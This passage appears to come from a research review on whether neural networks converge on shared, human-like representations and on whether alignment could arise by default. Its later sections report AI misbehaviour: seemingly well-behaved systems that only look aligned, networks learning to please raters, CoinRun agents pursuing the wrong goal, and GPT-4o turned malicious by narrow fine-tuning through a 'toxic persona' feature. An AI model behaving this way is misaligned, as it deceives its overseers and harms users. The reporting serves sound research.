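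One reason is width, the number of values in each vector. CKA can be computed from the sum of the squared covariances between the two networks' features. Squares are never negative, so chance covariances add up instead of cancelling. For two sets of d independent random features, measured on n items, CKA averages about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, this is 0.5 for 1,024 features and 0.89 for 8,192. The chance level of the neighbour score, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

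Depth also inflates scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher when there are more noisy scores to choose from. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. They recompute the scores for all layers with the same shuffle, take the best one, and repeat this many times. The threshold τ is a value that these chance scores exceed at most about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

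max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)),

where s is the best score with the correct captions. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability. Procrustes similarity measures how well one set of representations fits the other after the best possible rotation.

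| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that counts only close items showed no alignment after calibration. Better models therefore agreed more on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Comparing video networks with language models gave a similar result, although only the larger video networks showed a clear trend in shared neighbours.

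Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, because networks that agree on all distances also agree on neighbours. The reverse does not hold, as networks A and C show. The original case for the Platonic hypothesis also relied little on CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had reported only a very weak trend using CKA.

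### Can calibration hide a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating the best match over all layers can make a trend in CKA disappear. The best match may come from one pair of layers, while the threshold depends mostly on the pair with the highest chance score. Suppose the best match rises from 0.5 in a small model to 0.6 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.45. The calibrated score then falls from 0.38 to 0.27.

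They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between model size and the best CKA score over all layers, averaged over image networks.

| Family | Before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last layer of each network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. The trends also remained under a version of CKA whose chance level is zero.

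These results reopen the question of whether representations converge globally, but they don't answer it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depend on how researchers prepare the representations. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues skipped the first step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. The evidence that neighbourhoods converge can therefore also depend on this step.

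### Larger test sets and the shape of the whole

The neighbour score also depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compares pictures and captions in collections of up to 15 million pairs. In a larger collection, a given item's closest match is nearer to it in both the image network and the language model, but the two closest matches are often no longer the same item.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this decline to the test requiring finer distinctions as the collection grows. If a collection grows from 256 pictures to 16,384, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph may all be dogs in similar poses, and a caption may not contain enough detail to distinguish them. In their experiment, the median score between image networks and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But the score expected by chance fell even faster, so the median rose from about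 twice that level to about 14 times. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, from 10 to 100, the score stayed nearly the same.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) question whether the agreement is only local. Unlike the neighbour score, CKA covers the whole collection and depends on exact distances. To separate these two differences, they connected all the items by a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins everything together, and counted the links that two networks' trees share. This overlap generally increased with model capability, even after calibration. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of shared links to match, and the same happened with lists of neighbours. They conclude that networks converge much more on which items are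 related, both locally and across the whole collection, than on the distances between them.

The claim about the global scale is less secure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance but showed no clear trend with model size.

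### Why neighbours might agree when distances do not

Bangachev and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from how networks combine attributes. They assume that a representation is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute of the object, such as "animal", "furry" or "has wheels". Networks differ in their directions and weights, but a given object has the same attributes in all of them. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, objects that share many attributes are close together in every network, though how close depends on that network's weights.

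To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These sparse features often aligned better across networks than the original representations. Subtracting each network's average representation also consistently improved alignment, which suggests that part of the misalignment comes from a bias specific to each network.

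Their account also explains the effect of width differently. A wider network has more room for nearly perpendicular directions, so its attributes interfere less. In the 30 models they tested, the dictionary directions were closer to perpendicular in wider representations. Some of the higher alignment of wide networks may therefore be real, although the chance effect that Gröger and colleagues identified remains.

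### Translating text embeddings without paired examples

Translating one network's representations into another's is a stronger test of shared structure than a similarity score, and closer to what the theory of natural latents predicts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent passages of text. Their method, vec2vec, works without using any text embedded by both models, and in the main experiments it received a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts.

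The method maps both sets of vectors into a common space and from there into either model's space. One part of the training objective makes translated vectors hard to distinguish from real ones. Another makes a vector return to its starting point when it is translated into the other model's space and back. A third keeps the inner products between vectors the same after translation. Together, these constraints match the overall shapes of the two sets of vectors. In one test, removing any one of the tested components reduced the success rate from 91% to zero.

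Jha and colleagues counted a translation as successful if the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates for the Wikipedia and medical texts, or of 800 for the tweets. Three of the five main models were built on BERT, and the other two on different language models.

| Test texts | Both models built on BERT | Models built on different language models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 99–100% | 82–100% |
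| Tweets | 91–100% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 46–100% | 1–60% |

The BERT-based models hardly needed translation. On the Wikipedia texts, comparing their vectors directly found the right match at least 99% of the time, probably because the models inherited similar coordinates from BERT. Direct comparison almost never worked for the other pairs, so their high success rates after translation are the more significant result. The drop on medical records shows that the learned translation depends on the kind of text used in training.

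Translation to and from CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. The success rate for one pair of models fell from 92% to 1% when they used only 10,000 vectors from one of the two.

### A shared world, shared data or shared design

Networks might learn similar representations because they model the same world, because they learned from similar data, or because they have similar architectures and training objectives. Embedding translation does not distinguish well between these explanations, since all the models were transformers trained on human text. Huh and colleagues add that researchers may favour designs that imitate people or suit the available hardware, which would also make networks more alike.

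"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues that different networks learn similar representations because their data come from the same world. Its strongest evidence comes from colour. The paper derives a map of colours from how often they occur near one another in CIFAR-10 photographs. This map roughly matches the maps found in language models trained on text, and the map of human colour perception. Shared architecture is an unlikely explanation, because the photograph map was computed from pixel statistics rather than taken from an image network. But colour is a simple case, and people chose what to photograph and write about, so the match may partly reflect their choices.

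The experiment with captions of different lengths used the same networks throughout, so the rise in alignment must have come from the information in the captions. This is evidence against architecture as the only cause of alignment, but it does not show whether alignment comes from the structure of the world or from the data used to train the networks.

Model stitching can test whether networks need the same training examples to learn compatible representations. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues cite work by Lenc and Vedaldi, who successfully joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places. Both networks were convolutional, though they were trained on different photographs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*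 (2026) reports a similar result for networks that learn to predict how a simulated environment changes. A simple mapping between networks preserved planning performance for several pairs, with limits that depended on the architecture. These networks had learned the same environment, so either its structure or the shared data could explain the result.

Other results suggest that agreement between networks depends on their training data. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. Disagreement fell roughly with the inverse square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error does with sample size. Both kinds of model are trained on more examples of common words, so the finding is consistent with the idea that more data reduces noise around a shared structure. It does not show whether that structure belongs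 to the world or only to human language.

Shi and colleagues also compared how fast different pairs of networks lose shared neighbours as the test collection grows. Each doubling of the collection lowered the score by about a third for an image network paired with a language model, by about 14% for two image networks, and by about 1% for two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Networks with more in common therefore agree on finer details. The Pythia models shared both data and architecture, so the comparison cannot show which matters more.

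Controlled training experiments give the clearest evidence that networks can learn different representations from the same data. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress an input and reconstruct it. Multiplying the compressed representation by any invertible matrix, and the final layer by its inverse, leaves the output unchanged, so the task does not determine the distances between representations. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met the preset standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however many examples they used. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples upwards. The result only partly carried over to image networks. With 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

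In another idealised model, Shi and colleagues changed the objective instead. With enough examples, two contrastive objectives produced different distances but the same order of distances. This does not seem to explain why large models agree on neighbours but not on distances. When the researchers tested trained image and language models, rescaling the distances while keeping their order explained only about 0.1% of the mismatch beyond what a linear adjustment explained. Most of the remaining mismatch was in the order.

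In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that even perfect alignment would not show what the networks represent. If a horse in poor light activates the same internal state as a dog, that state could stand for "dog" or for "dog, or horse in poor light". Two networks with the same pattern of similarities could share this ambiguity. Landau and Keren suggest studying how later parts of a network use a representation, and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task.

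## Whether learned concepts match human concepts

Two networks can give an image the same neighbours without grouping it as people would. For example, both might place a photograph of a lizard close to photographs of leaves, because the colours and textures match, rather than with photographs of other animals. To find out whether a network's concepts resemble human ones, researchers need to compare them with a record of human judgements.

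### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. If the pictures show a fox, a cat and a starfish, someone who picks the starfish has treated the fox and the cat as the most similar pair. The task avoids numerical ratings, which people may use in different ways.

The main collection of such judgements, THINGS, uses pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Each is a concrete thing with an English name, so the collection doesn't cover abstract concepts such as "debt". For an early version, Hebart and colleagues gathered 1.46 million choices from 5,301 online workers.

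In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) gave networks the same task. For each triplet of pictures, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of representations. The picture left out of the most similar pair counted as the network's choice. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of human choices that the network matches, and guessing gives 33.3%.

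No method can reach 100% accuracy on THINGS, because people disagree. If 60% of people choose the same picture from a triplet, no single answer can match more than 60% of their choices. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets and estimated the highest possible accuracy at about 67%.

### Larger networks were not more human-like

Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that larger or more accurate networks were little better at matching people's odd-one-out choices. Odd-one-out accuracy had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy on ImageNet and no relationship with the number of weights. Networks trained with the same objective had similar scores even when their architectures differed.

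The objective and the training data mattered much more. Copies of one architecture trained with different objectives had clearly different scores. SimCLR, which compares each photograph with others, agreed with people better than Barlow Twins, although Barlow Twins was more accurate on ImageNet. Networks trained on pictures with text, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, generally agreed best. Agreement was good for animals and food but poor for sports equipment and royal objects, especially in networks trained only on ImageNet.

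The researchers then fitted a matrix W for each network to human choices, replacing the network's representation x with Wx. On pictures not used to fit W, the networks with the most varied training data reached 60% to 61.5% agreement with human choices. Those trained on 6.6 billion images did about as well as those trained on 400 million, so more data of the same kind seemed unlikely to close the remaining gap. The same matrices also improved agreement on two other collections, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

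A matrix can only reweight and mix what a representation already contains. Much of the information behind human judgements was therefore present in these networks, but had too little influence on the distances between pictures. This matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because the translation theorem is about whether one learner's concept can be computed from another's, and two learners can meet that condition while measuring similarity quite differently.

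### A teacher fitted to human judgements

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used human judgements to retrain whole networks. By then THINGS held 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, but only one picture for each kind of object. A large network retrained directly on so few pictures overfits them. It also forgets many of its earlier skills, as Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. Muttenthaler's team therefore trained a teacher model to label new pictures in place of people.

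The teacher was SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The researchers kept its weights fixed and fitted only a transformation Wx + b of its output. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, so that close neighbours stayed close. This was needed because maximising agreement alone can make a representation less useful for other tasks, as *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) had shown. The transformation raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%, against the study's ceiling of 66.7%.

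The teacher gives a probability to each of the three possible answers. If sᵢⱼ is the inner product of its vectors for pictures i and j, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair is

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)).

Suppose the inner products are 2 for the fox and the cat, 1 for the fox and the starfish, and 0 for the cat and the starfish. The starfish is then the odd one out with a probability of 67%, the cat with 24% and the fox with 9%. The researchers used the human choices to estimate how likely people were to give each answer, then fitted the teacher to those estimates rather than to the individual choices.

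Next they sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by the teacher's representation. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher labelled them all. Finally, they fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities q for these triplets. The students minimised

average of Σ q log(q/p) + λ‖θ − θ*‖²,

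where p is the student's own probabilities, θ its weights and θ* its weights before fine-tuning. The second term discourages a student from losing what it had already learned.

### The largest gain was between broad categories

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on Levels, a new set of human judgements they collected from 473 people. It has three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another.

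The table gives average scores for seven student models, calculated from the detailed results in Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues' (2024) preprint of the same title. The second column of scores comes from a control experiment in which the students copied a version of the same teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgements.

| Triplets | Original networks | Copying the unadjusted teacher | Copying the human-adjusted teacher | One person against the others |
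|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 44% | 55% | 67% | 62% |
| Fine | 52% | 58% | 61% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 87% | 91% | 94% | 89% |

Coarse judgements improved most, by 23 points on average. The biggest gain was in a large ImageNet classifier, from 35%, barely above chance, to 69%. A smaller classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits before fine-tuning, and as close to other animals afterwards. For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general image-and-text model, scored 61% on both coarse and fine triplets and 90% on class boundaries.

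The students score higher than the human figure on coarse triplets, but the two are measured differently, so this does not show that the students have reached a limit. Five people judged each triplet. The human figure is how often one person agrees with the majority of the other four, while a network's score is how often it agrees with the majority of all five. Suppose three people choose the starfish, one the fox and one the cat. Only the three who chose the starfish agree with the majority of the others, so the human figure is 60%, but a network that chooses the starfish scores 100%. At 67%, the students still differ from the majority on a third of coarse triplets.

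The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18.

### How much people contributed to better generalisation

Muttenthaler and colleagues report that fine-tuning also improved generalisation. They trained a simple classifier on each network's representation, using one labelled picture per class. Fine-tuning raised accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and one network's accuracy on a set of pet photographs became 2.7 times as high. The fine-tuned networks also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as new breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

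Copying a strong network probably accounts for most of the gain from one labelled picture, because students improved nearly as much when they copied a teacher that had not been adjusted to human judgements. The human-adjusted teacher was still better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage. The table shows that the adjustment contributed more to agreement with people, accounting for about half of the 23-point gain on coarse triplets.

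Robustness gains were also uneven. Across several variants of ImageNet, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on average, but the SigLIP students became slightly worse on corrupted photographs and on drawings and other artistic renderings. For the newer SigLIP2, the effect on these variants was negligible or harmful.

### Comparing errors with a human hierarchy

The odd-one-out task tests similarity, but people also arrange concepts in hierarchies: an oak is a tree, and a tree is a plant. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) use such a hierarchy in *Abstraction Alignment* to examine a model's uncertainty. For each broader concept, they add up the model's probabilities for all the concepts under it, then measure how much of the uncertainty disappears at the higher level.

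Suppose one network assigns an image a 50% probability of being an oak and 50% of being a maple, while another assigns 50% to oak and 50% to shark. Both have one bit of uncertainty about the specific class. For the broader category, the first network has no uncertainty, because oaks and maples are both trees, while the second still has one bit, between tree and fish. If the image shows a maple and both networks predict "oak", an ordinary accuracy score treats their errors alike, but only the first network split its probability between classes that the human hierarchy groups together.

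Combining such results over a whole dataset shows which human categories a model's outputs tend to match and where they repeatedly differ. A difference may reflect a flaw in the human hierarchy. In evaluations with experts, Boggust and colleagues found that the method could also suggest improvements to that hierarchy. Because the method examines a model's outputs, a good match does not show that the model's internal representation has the same hierarchy.

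### Too little invariance and too much

A network that agrees with people about ordinary pictures can disagree with them when someone searches for exceptions. An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. The network is not invariant enough, because its output changes even though the content of the picture does not.

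Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a network's output because they add up. Suppose a class score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker moves each number by 8/255, about 3% of its range, in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by 3,072 × 0.031 × 0.05, or about 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.09.

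Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the opposite failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, where a network's answer stayed the same even though the image's content had completely changed to a person. They used an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers from which it can recover the image exactly. The classification depends only on some of these numbers, the class scores. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first.

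Reducing a network's excessive sensitivity can worsen its excessive invariance. If a designer requires the output to stay the same for every change up to a certain size, and some of those changes turn one digit into another, the network must give both digits the same output. Standard robustness tests miss excessive invariance because they check only whether small changes alter the output.

Even for small changes, the problem remained unsolved in 2026. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. On ImageNet, these attacks may change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for some of the ranked networks on 1,000 photographs. The attack reduced one convolutional network's accuracy from 75.0% to 53.6% and one transformer's from 79.1%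 to 53.1%. It therefore succeeded on about three in ten of the photographs they had labelled correctly before it. RobustBench includes stronger networks, but progress on the ranking has slowed or moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose, counts 98 robust networks in the ranking's main CIFAR-10 category, none published after 2024.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* claims that a network can resist adversarial attacks without categorising images as people do. *MAME* studies metamers, which are different images that an observer cannot tell apart. It found that people and networks agreed fairly well on high-level features but not on low-level ones, such as fine patterns of light and dark.

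### Comparisons with brain activity

Another approach compares networks with people's brain activity instead of their choices. Researchers present the same material to a network and to a person in a brain scanner. They fit a linear map from the network's representation to the recorded activity, and measure how well it predicts activity left out of the fitting. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, found that language models' representations of captions match activity in the high-level visual areas of people looking at the pictures. The models received only text, so shared low-level image features cannot explain the match.

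It is less clear whether better models match the brain more closely. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) review 25 studies of language models and conclude that models and brains may share abstract structure. In one of these studies, Antonello and colleagues found that predictions of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size. But larger models also have longer vectors, so the linear map that predicts brain activity has more inputs. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the benefit of scale shrank or reversed. Vector length inflates this measure of brain similarity much as it inflates CKA between unrelated networks.

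Text prediction does not fully explain why language models match brain activity. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

### Whose concepts?

People disagree with one another, so it may be unclear which human concepts a network should match, but the amount of disagreement varies with the question. In Levels, one person agreed with the majority of the others on 89% of class-boundary triplets but only 62% of coarse ones. When people nearly all give the same answer to a triplet, a network that answers differently is still making an error. Lampinen and Greff report that, given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture.

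The human judgements behind these figures come from a limited group of people. Muttenthaler and colleagues recruited the Levels participants through an online platform and required them to be fluent in English and between 18 and 50 years old. The participants' average age was 32. The researchers list differences between individuals and cultures as a limitation but do not measure how much cultures differ. A network that matches these participants' judgements may match other people's less well.

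The agreement figures also combine differences between people with uncertainty within each person. If half of a group picks the knife from a knife, a table and a candelabra, and half picks the table, everyone may be guessing, or each half may be certain of its answer. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases, but response times can help because people who are unsure tend to answer slowly. In Levels, people took longer over triplets on which they disagreed, but the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.44, so uncertainty probably explains only part of the disagreement.

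Averaging people's answers hides the difference between disagreement among people and uncertainty within one person. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes the human side of such a comparison as "a representative human participant", although the answers come from thousands of people. The teacher in the 2025 study learned probabilities from the pooled answers, so it would represent two confident groups that disagree in the same way as one uncertain person. A student that copied the teacher perfectly could reproduce the group average without matching any individual's concepts.

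## From representing what people care about to acting on it

A system can represent what people care about without acting on it. A network that predicts human behaviour well probably represents what pleases and frightens people, but a blackmailer could use that knowledge as easily as a doctor could. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it acts on what people care about.

Wentworth argued in 2020 that alignment might come about without any special effort. In *Alignment By Default*, he imagines a network that first learns to predict large amounts of unlabelled data. People then train it further on some record of what they want. Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

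1. What people value, or a good stand-in for it, is a natural abstraction.
2. A network trained to predict learns this abstraction in a simple form, such as one direction in its internal representation.
3. The further training ties the network's behaviour to this concept, and not to something that merely accompanies it in the training data.
4. The tie holds when the system searches hard for whatever scores highest on the concept.

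Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He gave a 10% to 20% chance that, if they do, further training makes a system act on those values. Multiplying these gives 7% to 14%, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term. He halved that estimate for the long term, when the system would have to help align its more powerful successors.

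He expected deception to be the main cause of failure, though it need not be deliberate. If people try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to behave well, they also select systems that only look well behaved. Nobody could then be sure the method had worked. One reviewer of the essay thought even 10% was much too high.

### Trees and fairness

A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything the trees do, but would contain no simple variable for "tree". Real networks have to summarise, and many have a unit or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth expects networks to have something similar for humans, and for human values, which are one of the properties of humans.

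Fairness is a harder case than trees because two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what is fair. Suppose three people share a cake. One did most of the baking, and another is the hungriest. They could divide it equally, by work or by need. A good predictor would represent all three rules and who tends to favour each, but that knowledge would not give it a single concept of fairness to act on.

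Wentworth later said that almost everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between human values and the inputs to those values. He is confident that the inputs, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident that the values themselves are, because they vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does.

The same reviewer who objected to the 10% separates two meanings of "human values". One is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, which the reviewer could not recognise even from ten examples. The other is whatever people mean when they use the phrase. Any network trained on human text will learn this second meaning, with or without natural abstractions, but people use the phrase in contradictory ways. The reviewer prefers narrower targets, such as "I am following human norms".

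Commenters on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggest that the concept "good" comes from our evolution as social primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members. Human cultures might then share the concept even if intelligent social insects would not. Another commenter replies that instincts and concepts are separate. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, yet they have concepts of both. An AI system could likewise learn the concept "good" from human text without tending to act on it.

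### The pointers problem

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes a difficulty that arises even with concrete concepts. He models a person as an agent that chooses actions to maximise the expected value of u(X), where u measures how good a situation is and X stands for variables in the person's own model of the world. Most of these variables are latent. For example, a person can infer that a friend is happy from a smile or a tone of voice, but never observes the happiness itself. The person still wants the friend to be happy, not just to seem happy.

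An AI system that learns from people's judgements can confuse what happens in the world with what people see of it. Suppose it shows people news pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to a world whose pictures show mass graves, but they cannot mark a world down for graves that nobody photographed. The system may then learn that people prefer massacres to stay out of the news. Learning from what people do, instead of asking them, also misses some of what they care about, because many people care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect.

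Some of the variables may also not correspond to anything real. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy. If an AI system uses that person's model of the world, its predictions will be wrong. If it uses a more accurate model, nothing in that model matches the word "ghost", so the wish has no definite meaning in it.

The translation theorem described earlier gives a partial answer, because an AI system with a complete enough model can in principle compute any of a person's concepts that are natural latents, which probably include "tree" but not "ghost". Wentworth's claim about the inputs to human values therefore implies that most of what people care about has a counterpart in an accurate model, though it doesn't settle how much people care about each thing.

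### Learning ratings from 25 actions

Another reviewer of *Alignment By Default* restates the argument in terms of data. If human values are simple to express in the features a network has already learned, the network needs fewer labelled examples to learn them. It still needs some examples, and someone has to decide how the labels relate to the values.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested a small version of this idea. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at a post office. People rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another. Language models also judged the similarities. A simple learner then used kernel regression to predict the moral ratings from each model's similarity judgements, which it could not change.

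A small example shows why the similarities matter. Suppose the learner is given ratings of 20 out of 100 for "steal sweets" and 80 for "return a wallet", which are 30 below and 30 above the midpoint of 50, and treats the two actions as unrelated. For the new action "steal a wallet", a human-like similarity might be 0.8 to stealing sweets and 0.2 to returning a wallet. The predicted rating is then 50 − 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 30 = 32. A model that compares mainly the objects might reverse the two similarities, which would give a prediction of 68.

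In the experiment, the learner first practised on 25 of the actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received that action's rating, with a little noise. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. The researchers repeated this with similarities from 16 embedding models and several versions of GPT. The more closely a model's similarities matched the human ones, the higher the average rating of the learner's choices, and the fewer actions rated below 50 it chose. This held both during practice and on the new actions.

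The pattern also appeared for most of the ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where human-like similarities made no significant difference on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

The experiment was small, and all the actions came from one category of a dataset on ethics. The ratings were averaged over 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging hides the disagreement that makes fairness difficult. A stronger language model may have both more human-like similarities and a better understanding of text in general, so comparing models cannot separate the two.

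Wynn and colleagues varied the similarities directly in more than 2,300 simulated runs. Learners did worse as the similarities became less accurate, and once the similarities were inaccurate enough, learners did worse than a standard method that used no similarities. But the researchers had computed the accurate similarities from the same scores that the learners had to discover, so the setup nearly guaranteed this result.

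### An agent that ran past the coin

In that experiment the learner received the human ratings themselves, and nothing else in its world could take their place, although usually something can. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

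One agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward and, in training, was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), such an agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a character that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident.

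The agent had relied on a spurious feature, but the consequences differ from those of misclassifying a photograph. An agent that keeps its skills in a new setting can use them to bring about a result that nobody wanted, whereas one that loses them mostly fails to do anything.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the reward's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

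Sometimes the training data do not determine which goal is right. Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit its training equally well, and its inductive bias favoured colour over shape.

These agents learned from pixels and rewards alone, so they had no existing concept of a coin that training could link to the reward. Wentworth's argument depends on the network already having the relevant concept. He hopes that if a network already represents human values, using that representation will be easier than learning a substitute.

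For human ratings, the most persistent substitute is the rating process itself. Suppose human raters label 1,000 answers and get 100 wrong. If the mistakes are random, a network that labels answers by their real quality agrees with 90% of the labels, and no other rule would do better on new answers. If all 100 mistakes are approvals of confident falsehoods, a network could reach 100% by predicting what raters approve of. The labels therefore have to be accurate enough to identify human values, with errors too irregular to learn. Wentworth concedes that there may be no data that meets both conditions.

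### Narrow training, broad change

Language models have many concepts before anyone trains them on a particular task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause. Training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on bad car advice and then asked for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and in reasoning models that learned from rewards instead of example answers.

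The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed inside GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original model to see how its answers changed.

Ten features had a particularly strong effect. The strongest normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

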